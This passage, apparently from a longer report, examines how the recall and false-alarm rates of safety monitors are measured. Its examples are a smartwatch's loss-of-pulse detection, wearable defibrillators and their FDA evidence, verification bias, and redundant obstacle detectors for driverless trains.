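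Google's instructions for use, *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), report one false call in 7.75 user-years, from 131 people in a single study. The FDA's file gives the same result as a "day-level specificity" of 99.965%. The two figures agree, since 7.75 years is about 2,830 days and one day in 2,830 is 0.035%. If the 21.67-year total includes this study, all three figures may describe the same false call.

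The FDA's file gives an interval of 99.804% to 99.999%, and its lower end corresponds to a false call every 1.4 years. (Google's instructions print the lower end as 99.980%, which must be a mistake, because it is higher than the estimate itself.)

A specificity means little unless the reader knows what counts as one decision. Somani and Rogers (2024), in *Just in time*, describe another research group's smartwatch algorithm with a specificity of 99.9%. Such an algorithm would give a false alarm about every three years if it made one decision a day, but more than one a day if it made a decision every minute.

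The FDA's file also gives an average of one emergency call per 75 person-years in normal use. This includes true and false calls, so false calls may be rarer in normal use than in the studies, although 75 years is well inside both intervals. Users cancelled more than 98% of alerts before a call. If both figures describe the same people, wearers got at least 50 alerts for every call, or an average of at least one alert per person every year and a half.

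### Recall measured with a cuff

For the recall tests, volunteers wore the watch on an arm whose blood flow the researchers had cut off. Some acted out situations in which people lose their pulse, such as sleep. According to *Loss of Pulse Detection* (Rudrapatna and Gadh, 2024), the team also hired stunt actors, who put on tourniquets and then fell as if their hearts had stopped.

| Source | Test | Recall | 95% interval |
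|---|---|---|---|
| FDA file | 135 people | 69.3% | 64.3% to 74.1% |
| FDA file | The same, adjusted for simulated collapses | 64.5% | 55.7% to 74.2% |
| HospiMedica, on the *Nature* paper | Cuff test | 67.2% | 64.3% to 70.1% |

The last interval is about as narrow as 1,000 independent trials would give. The main advantage of cuff tests over waiting for real cardiac arrests is that the researchers could repeat them as often as volunteers would allow. But the interval covers only the uncertainty about further cuff tests of the same kind, so the recall for real arrests could easily lie outside it.

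The average may also hide differences between groups. Dark skin absorbs more green light, so the developers recruited people with a range of skin tones, and Shah and Sunshine say they designed the algorithm so that recall would not differ appreciably among them. But only 4 of the 135 participants in the main study had skin in the two darkest shades of a ten-shade scale, so a substantial drop in recall for that group would be hard to detect.

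The watch missed a third of the staged events, while the algorithm that Somani and Rogers describe had a recall of 98%, but the two figures come from different tests. Google also had strong reasons to keep false alarms low, because a watch worn by very many people could otherwise flood emergency lines. The watch prompts the wearer only after a pulse has looked absent at each of three steps, and every additional step can rule out a true event as well as a false one.

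### Comparing a cuffed arm with a stopped heart

The cuff results apply to real arrests only if the watch receives much the same signal when the heart stops as when a cuff closes the artery. Google's researchers checked this with patients who were already scheduled for a test of their implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm. In this test, a cardiologist sets off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping blood, and lets the defibrillator end it. The patients agreed to wear the watch during the test.

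The published comparison between patients whose hearts had stopped and volunteers whose arms were cuffed uses one measurement. Software can split a light signal into frequencies, and a pulse of 60 to 120 beats a minute appears as a strong component at one to two cycles per second. The researchers measured the strongest component left at normal pulse frequencies after the pulse had stopped. They found no significant difference between the two groups, so they collected the rest of their danger data with cuffs.

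This is a sensible check, and a wrist without fresh blood plausibly looks similar either way. But "no significant difference" doesn't mean the signals are the same, and Shah and Sunshine don't say how many patients took part. With ten people in each group, for instance, a standard test would have an 80% chance of finding a difference only if it were at least 1.3 times the normal spread between people.

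The comparison also covers only part of what the algorithm uses. It measures the signal that remains after the pulse is lost, while the algorithm's first step responds to the drop in the signal. The network also combines light and movement data in ways that a single number can't capture. A stronger test would run the finished algorithm on the patients' recordings and report how many losses of pulse it detected.

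Postema's *Ring-type PPG sensor for the detection of ventricular arrhythmias* reports a study closer to that test, in which 25 patients undergoing heart procedures wore a sensor as a ring. They had 27 episodes of ventricular fibrillation, and the ring's recordings showed the loss of blood flow in all 27. If the episodes were independent, this result would rule out a recall below about 90%, but independence is doubtful because some patients had more than one episode. The study shows that a light sensor on the hand can detect a real loss of pulse, though it doesn't give a recall for Google's watch.

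Even perfect detection in a hospital laboratory would leave several differences from a collapse at home:

- **How the pulse stops.** Ventricular fibrillation and a cuff both stop it abruptly. Google says that loss of pulse can also follow an overdose, poisoning or breathing failure, where the pulse may fade over minutes. The algorithm's first step looks for a sudden drop.
- **Movement.** A volunteer can keep still, and so can a sedated patient. The FDA's file lists hand and finger movements during the pulseless period among the things that limit detection.
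- **Who is wearing the watch.** The patients in the comparison had implanted defibrillators because of their high risk, and people diagnosed with a high risk of sudden cardiac death are not supposed to rely on the feature. Google also hasn't tested it on people with reduced blood flow to the wrist.

Sunshine says only that the hospital recordings helped confirm that what the team was building looks like "some subset of pulseless events".

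A cuffed arm also resembles a known cause of false alarms. Google's instructions warn that a wearer who falls asleep on an arm may get an alert because the position restricts blood flow to the wrist. The heart is still beating in both cases, but the same signal counts as a danger in the cuff test and as safe when the wearer is asleep on an arm. In use, the difference is whether the wearer responds.

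### True and false calls per million user-years

Dividing the 4.4 million arrests a year by a world population of 8.1 billion gives about 540 arrests per million person-years. One false call in 21.67 user-years is about 46,000 per million user-years. The table shows what happens if recall in real arrests is higher or lower than in the cuff test, assuming that users have arrests at the worldwide rate and always wear the watch. The last column instead uses the rate from normal use, which gives about 13,300 calls of both kinds.

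| Recall in real arrests | Arrests detected | Arrests missed | True calls, at the study's false-call rate | True calls, at the rate from normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 540 | 0 | 1 in 86 | 1 in 25 |
| 67% | 362 | 178 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 37 |
| 30% | 162 | 378 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 82 |
| 10% | 54 | 486 | 1 in 860 | 1 in 250 |

In every row, nearly all calls are false, even if the watch detects every arrest. The number of false calls hardly depends on recall, so if recall is really 10%, emergency services handle about the same number of false calls with less than a sixth of the benefit.

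The true shares are probably lower still. Many arrests happen to people with known heart disease, whom the instructions exclude, and users take the watch off to charge it. If users have arrests half as often as the average person, the watch detects half as many.

Shah and Sunshine estimate the benefit by treating a detected arrest as if someone had witnessed it. Raising survival from 4% to 20% would then save about one life for every six unwitnessed arrests detected. The share of arrests that are unwitnessed is uncertain. *Rationale and design of the BECA project*, which describes a Dutch-led programme on the same problem, puts it at 29.7% to 63.4%, compared with the 75% mentioned earlier. If the share is between 30% and 75%, the watch would save 17 to 43 lives per million user-years at 67% recall, and 3 to 6 at 10% recall.

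Even those figures are optimistic, because a witness can start chest compressions at once, while a watch can only call for help, and the ambulance crew may find the door locked. Witnessed and unwitnessed arrests could also differ in other ways that affect survival. Shah and Sunshine themselves describe witness status as a "theoretical intervention".

In the best case, the watch therefore makes about 1,100 false calls for each life saved at the study's rate, or about 300 at the rate from normal use. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false call does. A call-taker who can settle it quickly loses a few minutes, but an ambulance sent to a sleeping person is unavailable for someone else. In many countries, trained call-takers sort emergency calls before sending help. Google consulted emergency services before writing the recorded message, so that call-takers would know a watch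 placed the call.

An evaluator can't work out the recall here from the total alarm rate, as described earlier. Of the 13,300 calls per million user-years, between 0 and 540 would be true, depending on the recall. The evaluator would therefore have to know the false-call rate to within about 4% to distinguish a recall of zero from one of 100%, but the highest plausible false-call rate from the studies is over 200 times the lowest.

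### What the FDA cleared

The FDA cleared the feature through a route that requires a new device to be as safe and effective as one already on the market. The older device was a Fitbit feature that notifies people of signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Fitbit, which Google owns, applied for the clearance. Both features use light sensors at the wrist, need the wearer to be still, and leave diagnosis to doctors.

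The comparison works less well for misses. Someone whose watch misses an episode of atrial fibrillation will often have more episodes, and a doctor may find the problem later, but when someone collapses alone there is usually no later opportunity to detect the emergency. According to the application, the differences between the devices raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

This is defensible because the cleared claim is limited. The feature may identify loss of pulse, alert the user and attempt an emergency call. Google doesn't claim that it catches every case, and someone who gets no alert may still have lost their pulse. It works "opportunistically", when the wearer is still and the data are good enough.

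The FDA's rules for this type of device require clinical tests of the algorithm "under anticipated conditions of use", as reproduced in *SDY · Loss Of Pulse Notification Software* by the consultancy Innolitics. An inflated cuff isn't such a condition, so the FDA evidently accepted it as a stand-in. Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature* reproduces further requirements, including tests of signal quality and of whether people can use the device correctly after reading its labelling. The labelling must summarise the clinical tests and describe situations in which the device may perform worse than expected.

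The resulting warnings limit the harm from a missed loss of pulse. The feature isn't for anyone under 22 or known to be at high risk of sudden cardiac death, and it must not replace a prescribed heart monitor. Google also lists other groups in whom the feature hasn't been tested, including pregnant women and people with sickle cell disease, and says it can't guarantee that a call will connect.

Within these limits, the watch only adds to other safeguards, like a helicopter gearbox monitor without maintenance credit, so it can save lives even if it detects only 10% of pulse losses. If someone stops using a prescribed monitor because they have the watch, they could die from a loss of pulse that the watch misses, when the prescribed monitor would have saved them.

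People may also change their behaviour in ways that no label can prevent, such as checking less often on a relative who lives alone. In Google's interview, the product director Florence Thng says the feature gives people "peace of mind" and compares it to airbags. She and Sunshine also say clearly that it won't catch everything, but buyers may remember the comparison better than the warning.

### Looking for misses after sale

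In its clearance letter, the FDA reminds the company of duties that apply to medical devices generally. The company must report adverse events, correct problems through its quality system, and check whether later changes need a new application. The letter contains no request for a study of how many real arrests the watch detects.

Ordinary reporting reveals false alarms much better than misses. When a wearer cancels a check-in, the watch displays an optional questionnaire about the probable cause. A wearer whose cardiac arrest the watch missed can't fill one out, and if they died alone, their family may not know that the feature was on or that it should have called emergency services.

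Evidence from real arrests has only begun to appear. In *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) describe the automated detection of an arrest that nobody had induced, at the end of a patient's life. To their knowledge, it is the first such detection described in detail. The case shows that detection can work outside a staged test, but the watch used a different algorithm from Google's, and a single success rules out only a recall below 5%. A report of a first detection also has to be about a success, so it can't contribute to an unbiased estimate of recall.

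The BECA project is more systematic. It includes volunteers wearing cuffs, patients undergoing heart procedures, and people at high risk of cardiac arrest who wear the watch in case one occurs. Including high-risk people shortens the wait for real arrests. At the average rate, it would take about 54,000 user-years to see 29 arrests, the minimum needed to support a claim of 90% recall. If 2% of the high-risk wearers had an arrest each year, it would take 1,450 user-years. The results would still need checking in ordinary users, whose arrests may have different causes.

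A company already selling a watch could collect 54,000 user-years by waiting. It would then have to match the watch's records with ambulance and death records, with the users' consent, to find the arrests that led to no call. Following up only the calls would be easier, since the ambulance crew usually learns whether the person had a pulse. The company could then count how many calls were correct and combine that count with the rate of arrests among users to get a rough estimate of recall.

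Since a June 2026 update, the watch also texts contacts the wearer has chosen when it detects a loss of pulse, PhoneArena (2026) reports. Google has also released a similar feature for people who stop breathing. Google's *How your Pixel Watch steps in if you stop breathing* describes checking this feature for false alarms on hundreds of thousands of hours of real-world data. For examples of stopped breathing, the company again used medically supervised simulations, according to Android Authority.

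## Medical devices: defibrillators that must recognise a lethal rhythm

A smartwatch that detects a loss of pulse can only call for help. A defibrillator can restore the heartbeat with an electric shock, but only in some cardiac arrests, and an automatic one must decide by itself whether a shock is needed. Unlike the watch's makers, its designers can test a detector on hundreds of real arrests, because ambulance crews and hospitals record the heart's electrical signal during them.

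### The decision and its two errors

A defibrillator reads the heart's electrical signal, the electrocardiogram (ECG), and classifies the rhythm as shockable or not. The shockable rhythms are ventricular fibrillation and rapid ventricular tachycardia, in which the lower chambers beat so fast that they may pump little blood. A shock doesn't help a healthy rhythm or restart a heart that has no electrical activity (asystole).

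According to EENA's *AED mapping emergency response 2023 update* (2023), chest compressions keep some blood moving, but only a shock ends fibrillation. A missed fibrillation is therefore usually fatal unless someone else brings a defibrillator. A needless shock hurts and can burn the skin. It can also set off a fatal rhythm in a heart that was working, a risk listed in the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for the Jewel wearable defibrillator.

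A bystander attaches a public defibrillator only to someone who has already collapsed. A wearable defibrillator analyses the rhythm all day, for weeks or months, in people at risk of cardiac arrest who can't have an implanted one or don't want one. It sounds an alarm before giving a shock, and a conscious wearer can press a button to cancel the shock, which prevents most needless shocks but not needless alarms. *Experience with a Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillator in 436 Patients* (Nägele, Groene and colleagues, 2022) reports 3,135 alarms in 23,527 days of wear, 38 of them correct. None of the patients received a shock. In a Swiss registry, *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators*, 3.7% of the alarms lasting at least 30 seconds were for a shockable rhythm, and 91% came from signal disturbances.

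These alarms can wake and frighten people, who may then stop wearing the device. Poole, Gleva and colleagues (2022), in *A wearable cardioverter defibrillator with a low false alarm rate*, cite a randomised trial in which 75% of the deaths among patients given a wearable defibrillator occurred while they weren't wearing it. In the Swiss registry, however, patients with many alarms wore the device for as many hours a day as the others. An average of daily hours can hide the effect of alarms on whether people give up the device altogether, which Poole and colleagues consider unclear.

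### Minimum standards for both errors

In 1997 the American Heart Association (AHA) recommended a way to test the detectors in public defibrillators. For each type of rhythm, it set a minimum number of recordings, a goal for the observed result, and a limit on how bad the true result could plausibly be. The table restates the AHA's specificity goals as false-alarm rates, and its last column gives the highest value allowed for the one-sided 90% confidence limit.

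| Rhythm | Minimum recordings | Goal | Worst value allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse fibrillation (large waves) | 200 | Recall above 90% | 87% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | 50 | Recall above 75% | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | 100 | False alarms below 1% | 3% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | 30 | False alarms below 5% | 12% |
| Asystole | 100 | False alarms below 5% | 8% |
| Fine fibrillation (small waves) | 25 | Report only | – |
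| Other ventricular tachycardia | 25 | Report only | – |

(Poole and colleagues print the goal for normal rhythm as a sensitivity, which must be a slip, because the FDA's files give it as a specificity.)

The columns are consistent with one another, since a device that recognised exactly 180 of 200 coarse fibrillations would have an observed recall of 90% and a lower confidence limit of about 87%. Designers therefore can't pass by testing a handful of easy recordings, and the null monitor, which never alarms, fails the requirement in the first row. But the AHA set no minimum for fine fibrillation, so a device could miss every case of it and still meet the goals.

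The International Electrotechnical Commission's defibrillator standard, IEC 60601-2-4, covers rhythm detectors. Its third edition dates from 2010 and was amended in 2018 (IEC (2018)). Poole and colleagues say the standard requires testing against the AHA's recommendations, and *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* reports that American and international standards use these recommendations. The amendment also covers chest compressions, which disturb the signal. According to iTeh Standards' *EN 60601-2-4:2011/A1:2019* (2019), a device that includes compressions in its programme must interpret the rhythm correctly 20 seconds after the shortest interval of compressions.

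The AHA's false-alarm goals suit a public defibrillator, which analyses a few recordings from one collapsed person, but they are of little use for judging a wearable. Kestra's wearable ASSURE classifies a new ECG segment every 2.4 seconds, or 36,000 a day. If it misclassified 1% of them, it would make 360 errors over a day of healthy rhythm. Whether those errors cause one alarm or fifty depends on how they cluster and on how many segments in a row the device must classify as lethal before it sounds an alarm. A test on separate recordings doesn't show either of these.

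### A learned classifier tested on recorded rhythms

Element Science's Jewel, an adhesive patch defibrillator, received FDA approval in April 2025. Its detector is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees fitted to data. It classifies each ECG segment, a few seconds long, as shockable or not, and starts the alarm after a set number of consecutive shockable segments.

Element Science trained the detector on public datasets and its own database. For the final test, it used separately collected recordings from Jewel or from similar defibrillators with electrodes in the same orientation. It used only one recording per person, so the examples are close to independent.

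The ASSURE is an older design that the FDA approved in July 2021. Kestra tested it against the same goals. The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *ASSURE Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (WCD) System* (2021), describes a library of 1,683 segments from 590 patient cases. Kestra used the first segment of each rhythm type from each person. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

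| Rhythm | Jewel | ASSURE |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse fibrillation, caught | 202 of 203 | 202 of 204 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia, caught | 53 of 53 | 61 of 62 |
| Fine fibrillation, caught | 133 of 133 | 21 of 28 |
| Other ventricular tachycardia, caught | 26 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Normal rhythm, false alarms | 0 of 135 | 0 of 132 |
| Other rhythms that need no shock, false alarms | 0 of 51 | 8 of 219 |
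| Asystole, false alarms | 3 of 100 | 4 of 169 |

Both devices met every goal. (The FDA's table for Jewel gives a total of 306 recordings that needed no shock, but its rows add up to 286.) For coarse fibrillation, these results are far better evidence of recall than anyone has for gearbox cracks or for a smartwatch, because the tests used about 200 real examples of the danger.

The biggest difference is in fine fibrillation, where the ASSURE missed 7 of 28 cases. The two companies used different libraries, and one may have held easier cases, so this doesn't prove that Jewel is better at detecting it. A device's overall recall also depends heavily on the mix of rhythms. If half of the ASSURE's fibrillation cases were fine, its recall for fibrillation would be about 87%, compared with 99% if all were coarse. The recall for fine fibrillation is uncertain because it is based on only 28 cases,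 and its 95% interval runs from 55% to 89%.

### What rhythm libraries leave out

The most important omission is noisy recordings. Following the AHA's recommendations, Kestra excluded those in which the noise was more than a quarter as large as the main spike of the heartbeat. This makes sense for a device used on a person lying still while a bystander waits for the result, but a wearable has to work on someone who is walking, falling or riding in a car.

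Designers of wearables put much of their effort into rejecting noise, which could lower recall in ways that tests on a library of clean recordings can't detect. The ASSURE ignores any of its four ECG channels with very strong noise or poor contact. It also has a filter that learns the shape of the wearer's heartbeat during the first few minutes of wear, then responds less to other shapes. This helps it find heartbeats in a noisy signal, but fibrillation contains no normal heartbeats. Kestra presumably checked that the filter lets fibrillation through, though short test recordings may not give the filter time to adapt as it would on a patient.

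The way people collect the recordings also matters. An ambulance crew can start recording only when it arrives, minutes after the collapse, whereas a wearable should decide within the first minute. Hospitals capture the first seconds mostly when a cardiologist deliberately induces the rhythm. Kestra's library combines ambulance recordings and induced rhythms with earlier hospital recordings. The induced rhythms are real fibrillation, unlike the cuffed arms in the smartwatch tests, but they begin in a patient lying in a laboratory.

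A library test also scores segments one at a time, while treatment depends on a sequence of them. The ASSURE sounds an alarm only after five of six consecutive segments look shockable and a confirmation period has followed, lasting about 5 seconds for fibrillation or 45 seconds for tachycardia. Because it checks several segments, the device can recover from misreading one. As with repeated reviews of gearbox data, though, the extra checks help much less if the same cause makes it misread every segment.

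Finally, evaluators need to know which patients the recordings came from. The FDA notes that demographic information for the patients in Jewel's database is limited.

### ACE-DETECT: 3,501 days and four lethal rhythms

Kestra ran a trial called ACE-DETECT because a library can't show how often a wearable will disturb its wearer. Poole and colleagues, several of whom worked for Kestra, report that 130 patients wore the ASSURE for about 30 days in 2019 with its shocks and audible alarms switched off. The device instead recorded when it would have sounded a shock alarm.

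All the patients already had implanted defibrillators, which kept them safe and provided a second record of each patient's heart from electrodes inside the body. An independent panel of specialists reviewed the episodes from both devices. Most forms of shadow operation lack this second record, so a missed event goes unrecorded.

In 3,501 days of wear, the ASSURE recorded three false shock alarms, in two patients. Dividing days by alarms gives one every 1,167 days, but the reported rate is one every 1,333 because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between hospitals. The 95% interval runs from about one every 280 days to one every 6,700.

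The target for the ASSURE was fewer than one false alarm every 3.4 days, a figure from the manufacturer of an older wearable defibrillator, and the ASSURE beat it by a factor of nearly 400. That factor exaggerates the improvement in telling rhythms apart, because the older device sounds its alarm as soon as it detects a problem, while the ASSURE waits for confirmation. Before that wait, the ASSURE had wrongly detected a shockable rhythm 159 times, or once every 22 days, compared with once every 2.9 days in an Austrian study of the older device. False detections were therefore about eight times rarer with the ASSURE, and the wait removed all but three of the 159. The wait also delays the shock, which arrives about 40 seconds after fibrillation starts, or 80 seconds after tachycardia does.

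The trial produced much less evidence about recall. The implanted devices recorded 106 real episodes of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation, but 91 lasted less than 20 seconds. The ASSURE detected four of the other 15, in three patients. Poole and colleagues nevertheless report that it missed none, because they counted an episode as missed only if the rhythm reached 170 beats per minute, lasted 20 seconds and occurred while the patient was wearing the device. According to the FDA's summary, the 11 undetected episodes were either too slow or happened when the patient wasn't wearing it.

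This definition is reasonable for judging the algorithm. Doctors may not want a shock for every slower tachycardia, and no algorithm can detect a rhythm when the patient isn't wearing the garment. But a patient's protection depends on the whole system, including the rate threshold and the hours of wear, and readers can easily take "no missed events" as stronger evidence than four detections out of four. That result is consistent with a recall as low as 47%, or 37% if the two episodes in the same patient count as one. Only one of the four episodes lasted long enough to reach a shock alarm, partly because implanted defibrillators ended both episodes of fibrillation with a shock and one tachycardia by pacing the heart.

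In an editorial published with the study, the cardiologist Niraj Varma writes that the absence of misses validates the 99% recall from the library, though he also notes that there were very few events. His caveat matters more, because four events are too few to distinguish a recall of 99% from one of 60%.

The planners had expected few lethal rhythms. They needed 105 patients to test the false-alarm rate but enrolled 130 to improve their chance of seeing at least two. At the rate they observed, they would have had to follow about 940 patients for a month to collect the 29 episodes needed to support a claim of 90% recall.

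The ASSURE's detector is mostly hand-designed. It classifies a rhythm as shockable if the heart rate exceeds a set threshold and the main spike of each beat is at least 80 milliseconds wide by the device's own measure. It uses machine learning only to estimate which channel gives the most reliable heart rate. With rules like these, engineers can say in advance that the device will ignore a tachycardia of 160 beats per minute at its normal settings. They can't say as simply what Jewel's random forest will miss, so the coverage of its test library matters more.

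### Evidence from induced rhythms and from later use

In Kestra's second trial, ACE-CONVERT, doctors deliberately induced lethal rhythms (fibrillation or rapid tachycardia) in thirteen patients who were already having a heart procedure, then shocked them with the ASSURE. The first or second shock worked in every patient. But the doctor triggered the shock by hand, so the trial tested the treatment and not whether the device could recognise the rhythm. Element Science came closer to testing both together in an animal study, in which seven pigs wore a patch meant to detect fibrillation and stop it with a shock.

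Kestra's *Largest Real World Study of Wearable Defibrillators Confirms Strong Effectiveness and Safety* (2025) reports that the company followed 21,612 patients after approval, from November 2021 to July 2025. The main measures were how often shocks ended a lethal rhythm and how often patients received needless shocks. Shocks ended 100% of the lethal rhythms, according to MedPath's *Largest Wearable Defibrillator Study Demonstrates 100% Conversion Success in 21,612 Patients*.

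The 100% conversion rate covers only the rhythms that the device recognised, so it isn't recall. If 100 patients had a lethal rhythm and the device recognised 60 of those rhythms and ended all 60, its conversion rate would still be 100%. The registry is also poorly suited to finding the other 40. According to MedPath's *ASSURE WCD Clinical Evaluation*, the registry's results rest on data that include device recordings labelled by experts. The ASSURE saves an ECG only after its first detection criteria are met, so a rhythm it never detected leaves no recording to label. To find missed rhythms, researchers would have to start from the patients who died or collapsed while wearing the device.

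The American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Defibrillator for Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2024) reports similar measurements from the main trial of Jewel, which had 305 patients. Nine patients received 11 shocks. Nine of the shocks were appropriate, and a single shock ended the rhythm in eight of those nine cases. Those eight cases show that the device can detect a spontaneous rhythm in daily life and end it with a shock. The trial had no reported deaths related to the device, which is weak evidence against frequent misses, since a missed fibrillation would probably have killed the patient.

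The trial's main measure of effectiveness was a false-alarm rate, the number of needless shocks per 100 patient-months. It had to be below 2 and was 0.36. A patch that never gave a shock would have scored 0 and passed. The FDA also had the library results and the successful shocks, so it wasn't relying on this measure alone.

### How the FDA treats incomplete accuracy evidence

The registry is an extreme case of verification bias, the error that arises when a monitor's output influences which examples people check. Suppose a monitor covers 10,000 periods, of which 100 are dangerous. It detects 60 of these and raises 500 false alarms. Reviewers check all 560 alarms but only a random tenth of the 9,440 quiet periods, where they find 4 of the 40 misses.

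| | Checked periods only | After weighting | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60 of 64, or 94% | 60 of 100, or 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 500 of 1,440, or 35% | 500 of 9,900, or 5% | 5% |

Counting only the checked periods makes both recall and the false-alarm rate look far too high. Because the reviewers chose the quiet periods they checked at random, they can correct this by counting each one ten times. The corrected recall is imprecise because it depends on four misses, and the plausible range is roughly 37% to 85%. If they had checked no quiet periods, recall would have appeared to be 100%, and weighting could not have corrected it.

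The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests addresses this bias. The agency recommends comparing a test with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether someone has the condition. If only some of the people in a study get the reference test, the applicant should adjust the estimates to account for the rest. If no suitable reference exists, the applicant should report how often the new test agrees with another method, and shouldn't call the result sensitivity or specificity.

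The FDA also warns against rechecking only the cases in which the new test and the comparison method disagree. Those rechecks can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so they can only improve the new test's measured performance. Relabelling a robot's successful run as a failure because the monitor raised an alarm would have the same effect.

ACE-DETECT follows these principles well, because the implanted defibrillators monitored every patient whether or not the ASSURE raised an alarm. But the trial recorded too few lethal rhythms, and no adjustment can correct for that. The FDA accepted a trial that formally tested false alarms but only counted misses descriptively. The agency's evidence on recall came mainly from the library, and it listed death from failure to detect a treatable rhythm among the device's potential adverse effects.

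In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for comment on devices that use AI, proposing that applicants keep test data separate from training data, show that the test data represent the intended patients, report results for subgroups with confidence intervals, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. Even final FDA guidance of this kind isn't legally binding.

Jewel, which the agency approved three months later, fits the first of these proposals because its test recordings came from an independent collection. Subgroup results are harder to supply because the demographic information is limited. Even with complete records, the library would be small for subgroup testing. If a tenth of the people with coarse fibrillation belonged to some group, the detector could catch all 20 of their cases and still have a true recall for that group as low as 86%.

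## Rail: obstacle detection for driverless trains

Driverless metros have run for decades on closed tracks, where barriers and platform doors keep people and objects away from the trains. On an open railway, a train without a driver needs another way to detect a fallen tree or a person on the line, and engineers hope to use cameras and neural networks. They can film millions of hours of clear track but very few real obstacles. Unlike most of the fields covered so far, rail starts with a numerical limit on missed obstacles.

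### A limit on missed obstacles only

Railway engineers distinguish two ways an obstacle detector can fail. Reporting an obstacle on a clear track is a failure to the safe side, because the train stops needlessly. Missing an obstacle is a failure to the dangerous side, because the train may hit it.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) analyse a detector for freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. They define the hazard as the detector reporting "no obstacle" when one is present. The tolerable hazard rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which means this may happen at most once in 10 million hours on average. This corresponds to safety integrity level 3, the second strictest of four levels. They consider this level strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with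 a passenger train.

The limit doesn't restrict needless stops. A detector that always reported an obstacle would have a hazard rate of zero, but the train could never move. The null monitor does the opposite and never alarms. A false-alarm rate measured on clear track is therefore no evidence that a detector meets the limit.

The hazard rate also depends on how often obstacles occur. Gleirscher and colleagues assume two events every 24 hours, each either an obstacle or a badly degraded image. A detector that missed 4% of these would fail dangerously once every 300 hours. The same detector would meet the limit if such events happened only once in 400,000 hours, so checking a detector against the limit requires an estimate of how often they occur.

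### Searching for obstacles the network misses

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for estimating how often a neural network misses obstacles. It is based on the coupon collector's problem of how many cereal packets someone must open, on average, to collect every card in a set. With ten equally common cards and one card per packet, it takes about 29 packets.

In the test, the "cards" are groups of images that the network recognises as obstacles. Two images belong to the same group if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing on the way. The test then has four steps:

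1. Engineers draw random images from a large database of obstacles on tracks until every known group has turned up at least once, and repeat this many times.
2. If many of the images fit no group, the network is missing obstacles. The engineers train it again with more examples and start over.
3. If the images do fit, the engineers suppose that one more group exists, made up of obstacles the network always misses. They calculate how many images they would have to draw to be almost certain of finding one.
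4. They draw that many. If no such obstacle appears, they conclude with the chosen confidence that the list of groups is complete.

In a longer report on the method, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) add the probability of an undiscovered group to the measured miss rate to get a cautious total. They argue that showing the tests have covered the network's behaviour thoroughly requires using its internal structure.

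That is an advantage over testing on an arbitrary set of images, but it doesn't reduce the number of images needed to find rare misses. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one image from a hidden group, engineers must draw about 3,000 images if the group makes up one in 1,000, and about 300,000 if it makes up one in 100,000.

The result also applies to the database, not to the railway. If fallen trees make up 5% of real obstacles, but the database contains none and the network misses every one, the network's real miss rate is at least 5%. Engineers could not discover this by drawing more images from the database. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that a suitable database exists. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) reports that there was no public dataset of real railway obstacles at the time.

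### Multiplying six miss rates

Based on published results, Gleirscher and colleagues expected every image classifier of the time to miss at least 2% of obstacles, so their design combines several. One module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing with no learned parts. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, which is called voting to the safe side.

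If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
2. With two events a day, one module fails to the dangerous side 2/24 × 0.0016 = 0.00013 times per hour, or once in 7,500 hours. This is about 1,300 times the limit. (The paper prints 0.00006, which must be a slip.)
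3. With three independent modules, the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. The hazard rate is then 2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 290 times below the limit.

The last step amounts to multiplying six miss rates of 4%. Each rate is easy to support with evidence, because catching all of 74 independent obstacles is enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a detector misses at most 4%. The rest of the safety comes from the six misses being independent of one another.

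The six channels' errors may not be independent, even if the channels never influence one another, because some obstacles are harder to see than others. The rows of this table differ only in their mix of easy and hard obstacles. In every row, each channel misses 4% of obstacles overall, and the channels err independently on any given obstacle.

| Mix of obstacles | Share missed by all six channels | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the limit |
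|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 4 in a billion | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times below |
| Half are hard (8% missed), the rest never missed | 1.3 in 10 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 times below |
| A fifth are hard (20% missed), the rest never missed | 1.3 in 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 times above |
| A tenth are hard (40% missed), the rest never missed | 4 in 10,000 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 340 times above |

The hazard rate in the last row is 100,000 times the rate in the first, though a test of any single channel would give the same 4% in both cases. To meet the limit, all six channels may miss the same obstacle at most about once in 830,000 obstacles. Showing this directly, without assuming that the channels fail independently, would take a test with 2.5 million obstacles in which all six channels never miss the same one.

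Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of whether the two channels are independent. For each image, an algorithm marks the pixels that determined each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two channels' marks are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. If they aren't, the researchers conclude that the channels' misses are independent as well.

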